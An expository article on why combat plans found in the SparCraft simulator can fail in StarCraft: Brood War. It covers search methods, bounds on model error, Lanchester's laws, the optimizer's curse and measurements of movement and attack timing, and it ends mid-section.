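# Why plans that win in a game simulator can lose in the real game: the simulator-to-real gap, with StarCraft combat as the case

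## Why StarCraft bots plan in a substitute for the game

The simulator-to-real gap is the difference between what a plan achieves in a simulator, a program that imitates some environment, and what it achieves in the environment itself. The gap matters wherever people choose or test plans in a simulator because they cannot copy the original environment or cannot run it fast enough. Combat in StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998, is a convenient case to study. Players gather resources, build bases and send armies against each other in real time. Researchers write programs, known as bots, to play the game, and some of these bots plan their fights in a separate combat simulator. Anyone can then run the same fight in the game and the simulator and compare the results.

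One such fight puts 15 marines, slow infantry with guns, against 16. The smaller side follows a fixed rule, which players call kiting: shoot the weakest enemy within range, back away while the weapon reloads, then shoot again. *An Analysis of Model-Based Heuristic Search Techniques for StarCraft Combat Scenarios* (Churchill, Lin and Synnaeve, 2017) reports the results of running this fight 1,000 times in the simulator and 1,000 times in the game. The kiting side won every fight in the simulator, but its score in the game (the share of fights won plus half the share drawn) was 0.01. Marines in the simulator can pass through one another, so a wounded marine that backs away slips behind its comrades and out of the enemy's reach. In the game, the manoeuvre fails because marines bump into each other.

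The simulator used for planning lets soldiers walk through each other. Its developers knew about this omission and accepted it. The first reason is the number of possible actions a bot has to choose from.

### The size of a combat decision

The game engine, the program that runs the real game and determines what each command does, advances in steps called frames, about 24 a second, or one every 42 milliseconds. In each frame, a player may give a separate order to any unit. Orders take time to carry out because a unit has to walk to its destination and a weapon needs some frames to reload after firing. Both sides act at once. In *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues conservatively estimate that a unit has about ten possible actions in each frame. A player with 50 to 200 units therefore chooses among 10^50 to 10^200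 combinations, compared with about 35 moves in chess. A single fight is smaller than a whole game, but the same arithmetic applies. If each of U units has L legal actions, there are roughly L^U joint moves, so 15 marines with ten options each have 10^15.

*Fast Heuristic Search for RTS Game Combat Scenarios* (Churchill, Saffidine and Buro, 2012) cites an earlier proof by Furtak and Buro that deciding which side survives a fight is PSPACE-hard, even when the units cannot move. No known algorithm solves PSPACE-hard problems in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows, so any bot that has to act within a frame must settle for an approximation.

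The approximation that takes the least computation is a script, a fixed rule for controlling a unit. Under the script AttackClosest, a unit fires at the nearest enemy in range, waits in place while it reloads, and walks toward the nearest enemy if none is in range. AttackWeakest picks the enemy with the fewest hit points (the damage a unit can still absorb before it dies). Kiter retreats during the reload instead of standing still. A programmer can add a no-overkill condition to any of these, so that no unit shoots at an enemy if other units have already been assigned to deal enough damage to kill it. Scripts run almost instantly, and the strongest bots of the early competitions relied on them. But each script works well in some fights and badly in others. Kiting works well for long-range units against units that have to come close, but when both sides have the same range, the retreating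 unit mostly loses firing time.

A bot can do better by looking ahead. A chess program does this by copying the board, trying a move on the copy, following the consequences, and then discarding the copy. It needs a forward model, which is anything that takes a game state and an action and returns the next state. In StarCraft combat, bots usually look ahead with a playout. The program assigns a script to every unit on both sides, runs the forward model until one side is dead or it reaches a set limit, and uses the result to estimate how good the starting position was. If both players follow the same script and one wins, that player probably started with an advantage. The scripts are deterministic, unlike the random moves common in computer Go playouts, because units that move randomly take far too long to finish a fight.

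### What BWAPI permits, and how fast

A StarCraft bot cannot use the game itself as its forward model, though that would be the obvious choice. Blizzard never released the source code. Bots connect to the game through BWAPI, the Brood War Application Programming Interface, which volunteers built by reverse engineering. BWAPI's documentation describes it as a free C++ framework that lets a program read the relevant parts of the game state and control individual units. By default, it hides whatever the fog of war (the darkness over parts of the map where a player has no units) would hide from a human.

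Churchill and Buro (2012), in *Incorporating Search Algorithms into RTS Game Agents*, describe how a bot exchanges data and commands with StarCraft through the BWAPI interface. After each update, BWAPI halts the game until the bot's code has finished. During the pause, the bot reads the data it wants and issues commands, which wait in a queue for the next frame. BWAPI offers no way to copy the current state, try commands on the copy and return to the original, and the bot cannot undo a command once the engine has executed it.

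Even with a copying function, the engine would be too slow. Churchill and Buro reported in *Portfolio Greedy Search and Simulation for Large-Scale Combat in StarCraft* (2013) that it runs at no more than about 800 frames a second under BWAPI. They allowed 40 milliseconds for one search, enough for at most about 32 frames, or a little over one second of play. The kind of search they had in mind performs tens of thousands of moves in that time, and each move lasts at least one frame.

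Competitions set the limit of about 40 milliseconds. The game stands still while a bot computes, so a bot that took a minute would freeze the match for its opponent too. The 2011 competition at AIIDE, an annual conference on AI in interactive entertainment, gave bots 55 milliseconds per frame, and a bot that exceeded this too often lost the game. Under the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's *Tournament Rules* for 2025, each call to a bot should take no longer than 42 milliseconds. A bot loses the game once 320 of its frames have run past 55 milliseconds, ten past one second, or one past ten seconds.

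Combat gets only part of a bot's computing time, because the bot must also run its economy, scout and place buildings. In experiments meant to resemble competition play, researchers gave the combat search 5 milliseconds in 2012 and 10 in 2017.

### SparCraft

Most of this research uses SparCraft as the substitute, an open-source simulator of StarCraft combat by David Churchill, then a doctoral student at the University of Alberta. SparCraft grew out of the combat model in the 2012 search paper, and *Heuristic Search Techniques for Real-Time Strategy Games* (Churchill, 2016) describes its design in full.

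A SparCraft state holds the current time and the two sets of units. Each unit has a position, its remaining hit points, a type, and two clocks: the time t_a at which it may next attack and the time t_m at which it may next move. The type fixes everything that stays constant during a fight, such as weapon damage, reload time, range, speed, size and armour, and SparCraft copies these values from the real game, including the effect of upgrades. A unit can do three things. It can attack a target, move to a point, or hold its position for a set time. The two clocks determine which of these is legal at time t:

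- if t_a ≤ t, the unit may attack any enemy in range;
- if t_m ≤ t, it may move;
- if t_m ≤ t < t_a, so that it could move but is still reloading, it may also wait until t_a;
- if both clocks lie in the future, it has no legal action at all.

In SparCraft, a unit must finish any action it starts, so a unit moving to a point can't stop or fire until it arrives. This rule accounts for much of the simulator's speed, because it can skip frames in which no unit can act. If every unit in a fight has just fired at frame 100 and none can act again until frame 108, neither player's decisions can change frames 101 to 107, so the simulator jumps straight to 108. The real engine has to process every frame, including animations and path-finding. Churchill reports that SparCraft simulates several million unit actions a second. Even at one million a second, a 40-millisecond search could cover 40,000 unit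 actions, while the engine could run only 32 frames in that time.

SparCraft reaches this speed by leaving out parts of the game. The largest omission is unit collision, the engine's rule that ground units cannot pass through or stand on one another. Simulating collisions would take more computation and would also require a path-finding system like the engine's, because units that can block each other need a way to find routes around each other. Churchill and colleagues judged in 2017 that such a system would be slow to run and hard to reproduce accurately. SparCraft has no fog of war, so both sides see everything. Units travel at constant speed instead of accelerating. Spell casters are missing, and the 2013 version lacked units that carry other units, such as transports and bunkers. The original 2012 model also ignored projectile flight time and the regeneration of hit points and shields.

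Speed is the stated reason for leaving out collisions and fog, but it does not explain every omission. Churchill describes the spell casters as not yet implemented, which suggests unfinished work more than a deliberate trade-off. Without the game's source code, he and Buro could only infer many details from watching it. In 2012 they also argued that some gaps would hardly matter to bots that attack early, since spells come into play only later in a match. They set collisions aside, expecting the value of modeling them to become clear once people used the search in practice.

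SparCraft replaces two of the engine's calculations with constants. In the game, a unit running away from its target must turn around before it can shoot. SparCraft does not simulate turning, so it makes every unit wait a fixed number of frames, called the move penalty, between moving and attacking. The engine also counts a target as within range if any part of its rectangular outline is, whereas SparCraft measures to a point and adds a fixed number of pixels to every weapon's range. For their main experiments in 2017, Churchill and his co-authors set these constants to 8 frames and 32 pixels, which they had found by trial and error. They used the same values for every type of unit, even though units differ in size and in how quickly they turn.

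### Portfolio Greedy Search

The first search method built on this model was alpha-beta search considering durations, which adapts the classic chess algorithm. When both sides move at the same time, the search has them choose in turn but delays the effects of their moves until both have chosen. It also skips frames in which no unit can act. Churchill and colleagues showed in 2012 that, with under 5 milliseconds of search, it beats common scripts in simulated fights of up to eight units a side, but the number of possible joint moves grows exponentially with the number of units.

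Churchill and Buro introduced Portfolio Greedy Search a year later for larger battles. It assigns each unit a script from a small set, the portfolio, instead of searching individual moves, and uses playouts to improve the assignment one unit at a time. In the example below, a bot has three units, A, B and C, and a portfolio of two scripts, N (attack without overkill) and K (kite). The value of a playout is the bot's total hit points at the end minus the enemy's. The values are invented, but the procedure follows the published pseudocode.

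The search first assigns every enemy unit a default script, say N. It runs one playout in which A, B and C all use N and another in which they all use K, and keeps the better script, suppose N, as their starting point. It then picks one starting script for all the enemy units in the same way, using another two playouts. Next, an improvement pass goes through the units in order, tries each script on that unit while the others keep theirs, and keeps the script that does best.

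| Unit under trial | Scripts of A, B, C in the two playouts | Values | Script kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | N N N, then K N N | 10, then 14 | K |
| B | K N N, then K K N | 14, then 9 | N |
| C | K N N, then K N K | 14, then 17 | K |

A and C end up kiting, while B stands and shoots. Each script then supplies its unit's action for the current state, and the search returns those three actions.

The search took ten playouts, four to choose the starting scripts and six for the improvement pass. Three units with two scripts each allow only 2^3 = 8 assignments, so trying them all against a fixed enemy would have taken fewer playouts in this small fight. The search saves playouts when there are more units. For U units and P scripts, a single pass takes P × U playouts, plus 2P for the starting scripts, while the number of assignments is P^U. With two scripts and 15 units, that is 34 playouts against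 32,768 assignments. With 50 units, it is 104 against about 10^15. Each playout also takes longer with more units, so the running time grows with roughly the square of the army's size. On 2013 hardware, a full run of the search exceeded 40 milliseconds only in fights of more than 25 units a side.

The search leaves some assignments untried, and in a large battle it leaves nearly all of them untried. In the example it tried five of the eight, counting the two uniform ones at the start. If N K K, in which A stands its ground while B and C kite, were worth 25, the search would have missed it, because it chose kiting for A when B and C were both still assigned to stand their ground. A further pass over the units might find it, and the algorithm has a setting for additional passes. Another setting adds rounds in which the enemy's assignment is also improved and the bot then responds. The 2013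 and 2017 experiments both used one pass and no such rounds. In 2013, at least, higher settings did not fit into the time limit.

In SparCraft, Portfolio Greedy Search won every battle against every script that Churchill and Buro tried. With 50 units a side, starting out of range of each other, it scored at least 0.90 against both of the older search methods they tested. But these experiments used SparCraft both to predict the outcome of each plan and to run the actual battles, so marines could walk through one another in the battles exactly as they had in the playouts. Such experiments can distinguish a good search from a bad one but cannot reveal an error in the model, and until 2017 all published results for Portfolio Greedy Search came from experiments of this kind.

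### From the game to the simulator and back

UAlbertaBot, Churchill's open-source competition bot, connects the two programs in a loop that can introduce errors at every stage. At each step of a fight, it reads the game state through BWAPI and translates it into a SparCraft state. It searches inside SparCraft until its time is up, then translates the chosen actions into BWAPI commands and issues them to the real units.

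Errors can enter when the bot reads the game state, because BWAPI does not supply everything the simulator needs. It leaves out enemies hidden by the fog of war. Even for visible enemies, Churchill and Buro note, a bot may not have access to the time a unit last fired. SparCraft needs that time to work out when the unit can attack again, so the bot has to estimate it.

Translating the game state into a SparCraft state then discards information the bot has. SparCraft doesn't record which direction a unit is facing or how fast it is moving. A marine standing still and a marine running away from the enemy can therefore have nearly the same record, although in the game the running marine will need longer to turn and shoot.

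During the search, the playouts follow SparCraft's rules, which leave out collisions and acceleration and use two constants for turning and range. The playouts also depend on a guess about the opponent. In the 2017 experiments, the search cut off each playout after 100 turns and started by assuming that enemy units attack the closest target. If the opponent does something else, the forecast is wrong even if the simulator's rules match the game's.

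Translating SparCraft actions back into StarCraft commands is hard because the two work differently. An attack in SparCraft is a single step, but in StarCraft the unit must turn, approach, sometimes stop, and play part of an animation before it does any damage. If another command arrives before then, the engine cancels the attack, so a bot that issues new orders too soon can stop its own units from shooting. BWAPI does not report the exact frame when damage occurs, so Churchill and Buro had to work it out from animation data in the game's files.

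Commands also take effect after a delay, during which both armies keep moving. The delay lasts at least until the next frame, and the AIIDE competition sets latency to three frames. The engine adds some randomness too, since shots from low ground at a target on high ground sometimes miss and units start facing in random directions. Churchill found that deterministic scripts started from identical positions did not always produce the same result in the game.

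At the next step the bot reads the game state again, which corrects the positions and hit points in its simulator but not the simulator's rules. If the last plan sent a marine through a friendly unit, the new reading shows the marine stuck behind that unit. The search still leaves out collisions, so it may well send the marine the same way again.

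## Theory: how small model errors change the outcome of a plan

SparCraft may place a marine a few pixels from where the game engine would put it, or let it fire a few frames early. Errors this small can change who wins if they add up over the length of a fight or if the fight is close. A search that compares many plans also tends to pick one that does better in the simulator than it would in the real game.

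### Errors that accumulate

The basic result on how model errors accumulate is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards. It compares the rewards a fixed policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) collects in a real environment and in a model of it. At every step the program collects a reward between 0 and 1. The value V of the policy is the expected sum of these rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the value cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 and depends mostly on roughly the next 100 steps.

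To measure the model's error in a given state, take the probability it gives to each possible next state, subtract the true probability, and add up the absolute differences. This sum, the L1 distance, runs from 0 for a perfect model to 2 for one that is always wrong. If it never exceeds ε and the model has the rewards right, the lemma gives

|V_real − V_model| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

If ε = 0.01, the model puts at most half a percent of the probability in the wrong place at each step. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.0099/0.0002 = 49.5, so a policy worth 50 in the model could be worth almost nothing in reality, or almost the maximum of 100. The bound is so large because it grows with the square of the horizon, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. An error of 0.01 in the rewards would add only 1 to the bound.

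The usual proof is too pessimistic. It lets the model misplace a further share of the probability at every step, even when it has none left to misplace. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. The overlap shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − ε/2 per step, so after 100 steps with ε = 0.01 at least 0.995^100, or about 61%, remains. Their bound is

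1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)),

which comes to about 33 for the same numbers. No one can improve on it without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In the real environment of their example, the program stays forever in a state that pays 1 per step, so its value is 100. In the model, it has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. There its value is 67.

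Actual errors are often much smaller than the one in this example, where every error pushes in the same direction, the wrong state is the worst one possible, and nothing ever undoes the mistake. If the program could leave the bad state with a probability of one half per step, the model's value would be about 99 instead of 67, with ε still at 0.01. Combat contains both recoverable and lasting errors. A marine that is briefly out of place may lose one shot and then carry on, but a marine that dies by mistake in a playout stays dead until the playout ends.

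The lemma in this form guarantees nothing for a simulator like SparCraft, because L1 distance treats every wrong state as equally wrong. SparCraft predicts a single next state, so if it places one marine one pixel away from where the engine does, it gives the correct state zero probability and ε is 2, the maximum. Other bounds, some of which Lobel and Parr mention, use the distance between states and assume that similar states lead to similar successors. That assumption works better for a marine's position than for its survival, since a difference of one hit point can determine whether the marine dies or shoots back.

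### Looking less far ahead

If errors grow with the horizon, a planner with a poor model may do better by planning over a shorter one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed when this happens. They gave the planner a discount factor γ below γ_eval, the one they used to judge its results, and derived a bound on the resulting loss with two terms. With rewards of at most 1, the cost of neglecting later rewards is at most

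(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)),

which falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The other term covers the cost of planning in the wrong model. It rises with γ and falls as the planner gets more data to build the model from.

Their explanation is overfitting, the tendency of a flexible method to fit chance patterns in its data. At γ = 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in predicting what happens next cannot affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some version of the environment's rules, so the planner has more chances to choose one that looks best only because of errors in its model.

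Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions each. They estimated each model from 5 to 50 short runs and evaluated the resulting plans with a discount of γ_eval = 0.99. On average, the best planning discount was well below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. They found the same pattern in UCT, a tree search that estimates the value of moves from sampled runs. Intermediate search depths scored highest, and the best depth increased as the number of sampled runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

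More recent learned models behave similarly. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a test on four control tasks that varied only the planning horizon of already trained models. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. On three of the four, the return at 20 steps was between 8.8% and 85.8% lower than at the standard 6. The best horizon can also differ from state to state, because the model's errors do. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that shortens the horizon only in states where the model's accumulated error is large.

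It is less clear how far a StarCraft bot can use this advice. The errors that Jiang and colleagues studied came from too little data, whereas SparCraft's come from missing rules, and running more playouts will not add those rules. But Jiang and colleagues credit Petrik and Scherrer (2009) with an earlier result for models that are inaccurate because of approximations, so the effect does not depend on sampling noise. A short playout, however, stops before either side has won, so the bot has to judge the position from the hit points left. Kiting reduces firing time immediately and brings its benefit later, so cutting the playout short can hide a real advantage as well as an imaginary one.

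### Errors that cross a threshold

A fight usually ends with a winner and a loser, so a gradual change in the strength of one side can produce a sudden change in the result. The simplest mathematical account of this is Lanchester's square law, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of units on the two sides, α the rate at which one unit of A kills units of B, and β the corresponding rate for B. Then

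dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB makes both right-hand sides equal to −αβAB, so αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the fight. If it is positive at the start, B reaches zero first and A wins. The number of units is squared and effectiveness is not, because extra units both add firepower and spread the enemy's fire over more targets.

The law assumes that all units on a side are identical, that no reinforcements arrive, and that the fight continues until one side is dead. It also assumes that every living unit always has a target and can switch to a new one immediately. It accounts for terrain, range and movement only through α and β, if at all.

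A side with 15 units beats a side with 16 if α/β exceeds (16/15)², or about 1.14. The table shows how many units the law predicts will survive at ratios above and below this threshold.

| Effectiveness of the 15 relative to the 16 | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | the 16 | 5.6 |
| 1.10 | the 16 | 2.9 |
| 1.20 | the 15 | 3.4 |
| 1.30 | the 15 | 5.3 |

Suppose 15 units fight 16 equal ones, but a simulator overstates the damage output of the smaller side by 15%. The simulator predicts a win for the smaller side, but in the real fight that side is wiped out with between five and six enemies left. This is the same matchup as the kiting fight that the smaller side won every time in SparCraft and almost never in the game. Under the square law, overstating the smaller side's damage by about 14% is enough to change the predicted winner. Against 20 enemies, the overstatement would have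 to be about 78%, because (20/15)² is 1.78, so a 15% error would not change the prediction. A simulator can therefore predict lopsided fights well and still be unreliable in even ones, where a bot most needs a prediction.

The exact threshold depends on how well the assumptions hold. If each unit can fight only one enemy at a time and the rest must wait their turn, Lanchester's linear law applies, in which αA − βB stays constant. The threshold for 15 against 16 is then only 16/15, or about 1.07. In *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015) built a combat predictor on these laws and found that an exponent of about 1.56 worked best on average, which puts the threshold near 1.11. They obtained the exponent from fights in SparCraft, so it could be different in the game itself.

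Individual units have thresholds too. A unit with 40 hit points dies after seven hits from a weapon that does 6 damage. If a simulator overstates the damage by 10%, the unit still dies after seven hits. If it overstates the damage by 12%, the unit dies after six and returns less fire.

### Errors that the search selects

So far the plan has been fixed, but a planner uses its model to choose the plan with the highest predicted value. A plan can rank highest because it is good or because the model overrates it, and usually both are partly true. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

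*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, because the planner picks the highest estimate, and its true value is no higher. Its overstatement, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's overstatement averages zero, so the chosen option's must average zero or more.

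Suppose ten plans would each score 0.50 in the game, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Smith and Winkler calculate that the highest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. A bot that picks the plan with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its score by about 0.15 on average, predicting about 0.65 instead of 0.50. The average overestimate would be 0.085 with three plans and about 0.25 with 100.

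The effect shrinks when the plans' true values differ. Smith and Winkler also worked out a case with three options whose true values are equally spaced, and corrected their numbers in 2007. With a spacing of one standard deviation, the chance of choosing the best option is 73% and the overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations (the original paper printed 0.22). With a spacing of three, the chance rises to 98% and the overstatement falls to 0.07.

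Errors also do less damage when they affect every plan equally, because adding the same amount to every plan's value gives no plan an advantage. SparCraft's missing collisions, however, raise the value of a plan in which marines retreat through their own ranks and barely change the value of one in which they all stand and shoot. This biases the search toward the retreat.

A longer search gives the planner more chances to find good plans, but also more chances to find plans with large errors. If plans vary in true value and their errors are normally distributed and equally large for every plan, a longer search makes the simulator overstate the chosen plan's value by more, but the plan's true value still rises on average. A longer search can lower the true value when a few plans have very large errors. Suppose that 99 plans in 100 score 0.6 both in the simulator and in the game, while the other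 exploits a flaw in the simulator and scores 0.9 there but 0.1 in the game. The planner samples plans at random and chooses the one with the highest simulator score. If it samples ten, it chooses a plan that exploits the flaw about 10% of the time, and its average score in the game is 0.55. If it samples 500, it chooses such a plan more than 99% of the time, and its average score in the game falls to 0.10. The average score in the simulator rises from 0.63 to almost 0.90, so someone who checked only the simulator would prefer the longer search.

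These numbers are invented, but a general result supports the same conclusion. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost over all the plans it considers. Adding plans can never make this gap smaller. The paper also notes that candidate plans often lead to states unlike any in the model's training data, where its predictions are least reliable. A hand-written simulator has a similar weakness if its developers checked it mainly on the behaviour of ordinary scripts and a search then finds an unusual plan.

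### Wrong values and wrong choices

A planner that only compares plans can tolerate large errors if they don't change which plan scores highest. Suppose three plans would score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in the game. A simulator that scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 is wrong by 0.3 every time, but the planner still chooses the best plan. Another simulator scores them 0.54, 0.56 and 0.40. Its errors are at most 0.06, but the planner chooses the second plan and scores 0.1 less in the game than it would have with the best one.

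Lobel and Parr give a general limit on the loss. If no value in the model is wrong by more than e, the policy that is optimal in the model falls short of the truly optimal one by at most 2e. The loss reaches 2e when the model's value is e too low for the best policy and e too high for the chosen one. It also follows that errors smaller than half the gap between the best plan and the runner-up cannot change the choice. In the example, half the gap is 0.05, and the second simulator's error is slightly larger.

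A correct ranking is enough when the bot only has to choose between plans that the simulator has scored. But bots also use simulations to decide whether to attack or retreat, and for that they may compare the predicted result with a fixed threshold, such as an even chance of winning. A simulator that overrates every attack by the same amount then leads the bot into fights it should avoid, even though the attacks are ranked correctly.

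### Prediction accuracy and useful plans

The same distinction arises in experiments with models learned from data, which researchers usually train to predict the next state as accurately as possible and then use to plan for reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this difference in aims objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They compared accuracy with reward for 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a cart must balance a pole, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data from across the whole range of states.

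They then tried to make a model worse for planning without making it less accurate. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a heavy penalty for any loss of accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while the measured accuracy improved slightly. This shows that a model can score well on accuracy and still produce bad plans. Because they searched for this model deliberately, we can't infer how often ordinary training produces one like it.

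A model's average accuracy on test data can mislead, because a plan may depend on only a few states. Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to states near the best known trajectory, which helped on cartpole when data were scarce but requires knowing a good trajectory in advance. Other methods weight each error by its effect on the estimated value. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey such methods in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a model accurate everywhere is sufficient for planning but not necessary, because accuracy where the task needs it can be enough. By that standard, SparCraft's lack of spell casters does no harm in a fight between marines, but its lack of collisions may matter a great deal.

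Two papers from 2026 confirm the mismatch between prediction accuracy and planning success in world models, neural networks that predict how an environment will change, but they disagree about its cause. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three saved versions of one such model on TwoRoom, a navigation task. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. For nearby goals, the more accurate versions planned better. For distant goals, the two most accurate did worse than random actions. The versions also differed in how much past input they used, and the paper acknowledges that three versions are too few to separate the effect of this difference from that of accuracy. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines the same case, in which the planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away. It attributes the drop to the objective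 the planner was optimising and concludes that the model itself did not need to change.

If that is right, better prediction would not have helped, and other experiments also show no simple link between prediction accuracy and task performance. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) studies agents rewarded during training for correctly predicting the next state. When the researchers gave them mismatched states to predict, accuracy dropped significantly, but the agents kept a substantial part of their improvement on the tasks. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), more varied training actions improved offline predictions on three tasks, but all eight confidence intervals for the change in planning performance included zero, so the experiment does not show whether planning improved.

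These models learn from data, whereas SparCraft's developers wrote its rules by hand, so the results do not apply to it directly. They still suggest that judging SparCraft by its average error in unit positions is risky, because halving that error might not change the bot's choices.

### The numbers that theory leaves open

None of this mathematics predicts how large the errors are in StarCraft. The simulation lemma takes ε as given, and Lanchester's law takes the kill rates as given. Calculating the optimizer's curse requires knowing the spread of the errors and how much different plans share them. Nobody can derive these quantities from the fact that SparCraft leaves out collisions. The error from that omission depends on how many units are fighting, how close together they stand and which way they try to move, and the only way to measure it is to run the same commands in the simulator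 and in the game.

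## Frame-by-frame measurement: where the simulator and the game differ

Uriarte and Ontañón (2016) report in *Combat Models for RTS Games* that SparCraft's rules came largely from people watching StarCraft units frame by frame. Watching one unit at a time does not show how far a prediction drifts from the real game over a whole fight. In 2012 Churchill and Buro suggested using controlled experiments to measure how long actions take, and in 2015 Buro and Schneider did this for movement.

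### A duel replayed in the game

In *StarCraft Unit Motion*, Schneider and Buro (2015) set a Dragoon, which shoots from a distance, against a Zealot, which has to reach its target to strike. The units started 143 pixels apart on a horizontal line, so that the Dragoon was out of range and had to begin by moving. SparCraft simulated the fight and produced the commands for each frame. The Dragoon kited while the Zealot charged after it, stopping only to strike. Schneider and Buro then issued the same commands on the same frames in StarCraft and compared each unit's position with SparCraft's prediction.

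The commands in this replay stayed the same whatever happened in the game. A bot in a match rereads unit positions at every step, which prevents this drift in its record of current positions, but its playouts still drift because each one runs forward without correction.

The position error jumped at frame zero, when the Zealot received its first order to move, and again each time either unit stopped to attack and then resumed moving. The positions in SparCraft and the game soon diverged. According to Schneider and Buro, units in the game therefore get hit when they are out of range in SparCraft, and stop short of targets they are shooting in SparCraft.

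Since the jumps coincided with orders to move, Schneider and Buro measured how long units take to start. They moved units of 39 types back and forth and counted the frames between each order and the first change in position. Before each measurement, they moved the unit a short distance and held it still, so that it had stopped completely and already faced the right way. The delay averaged about 6 frames, or a quarter of a second, over fifty samples per type. In SparCraft, units start moving immediately, so a real unit that travels 4 pixels a frame would fall 24 pixels behind its simulated counterpart at the first order and another 24 at the next.

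The delay varied within some unit types, perhaps because some units still had to turn, but Schneider and Buro did not have time to investigate. They could not establish what caused the delay either. They suspected that the engine holds units back until the mouse-click animation finishes, which takes about as long. They noted that commands also reach the engine late, but not by 6 frames on the single-player map they used. A player's test from 2007 likewise suggests that commands take less than 6 frames to arrive. In the forum thread *on latencies and microing in advance*, SonuvBob reports that a worker unit in single-player mode started to react 80 to 100 milliseconds after a click, or only two or three game frames. That would count against the click-animation explanation too, unless the worker's first reaction was to turn on the spot.

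Adding a fixed delay of 6 frames to SparCraft removed most of the position error in the duel. Smaller spikes remained whenever a unit attacked, but each shrank to almost nothing by the end of the attack. Schneider and Buro infer that SparCraft allows roughly the right total time for an attack but puts the pause on the wrong frames. The simulated Dragoon keeps moving after the real one has stopped, then stands still while the real one catches up.

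### Units that gather speed

Schneider and Buro report that neither Dragoons nor Zealots accelerate, so the duel could not reveal errors from acceleration. Many other units do accelerate, but SparCraft moves them all at constant speed. To measure the difference, Schneider and Buro sent units 1,000 pixels in a straight line from a standing start, again 50 times per unit type.

If acceleration is constant, a unit that starts from rest has covered a distance d = ct² after t frames, where c is half the acceleration. For measured distances d_i at frames t_i, the value of c with the smallest squared error is

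c = Σ d_i t_i² / Σ t_i⁴.

The formula holds only until the unit reaches top speed, so they also had to find the frame at which that happens. They tried every frame up to 150, by which time all units had reached top speed. For each frame, they fitted c to the data before it, assumed constant speed after it, and calculated the mean squared error over the whole run. They kept the frame with the lowest error. For the Arbiter, a flying Protoss unit, the mean squared error was at most about seven, which means an error of less than 3 pixels.

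Omitting acceleration can matter a good deal. Suppose a unit accelerates steadily to a top speed of 5 pixels a frame over 20 frames. It covers 50 pixels in that time, while a unit that starts at top speed covers 100. The accelerating unit then stays 50 pixels behind for the rest of the run, about twice the 24 pixels lost to the start delay in the earlier example.

Schneider and Buro left adding the fit to SparCraft for future work. They conclude that correcting for both the delay and the acceleration removes most of the position error, but they show a replayed fight before and after correction only for the delay.

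### When a shot counts

The remaining spikes came from attacks, which have more complicated timing than movement. Churchill and Buro divided a StarCraft attack into eleven steps.

| Step | What happens | Effect of a new command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The unit is idle or carrying out another order | The unit obeys |
| 2 | The bot issues the attack command | Cancels the attack |
| 3 | The unit turns to face its target | Cancels the attack |
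| 4 | It approaches until it is in range | Cancels the attack |
| 5 | It stops, if its type has to stop before firing | Cancels the attack |
| 6 | The attack animation begins | Cancels the attack |
| 7 | The animation runs until the weapon does its damage | Cancels the attack |
| 8 | Some types play further compulsory frames | Damage already done |
| 9 | The rest of the animation plays | Cuts the animation short |
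| 10 | The weapon reloads | The unit obeys but cannot shoot yet |
| 11 | The sequence returns to step 3 | – |

A kiting unit should retreat as soon as step 7 ends. If the order to retreat arrives one frame too early, the unit does no damage, and a late order wastes time it could have spent moving away.

BWAPI has no signal for the end of step 7. It offers two functions, isAttacking and isAttackFrame, which it works out from the animation that the unit's image is playing. Both become true at step 6. The second stays true until the end of step 9 and the first until the end of step 10, so neither changes when the damage occurs. Churchill and Buro therefore took the length of the animation from StarCraft's own script files, which they read with a tool called PyICE, and calculated

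damageFrame = startAtk + atkFrames.

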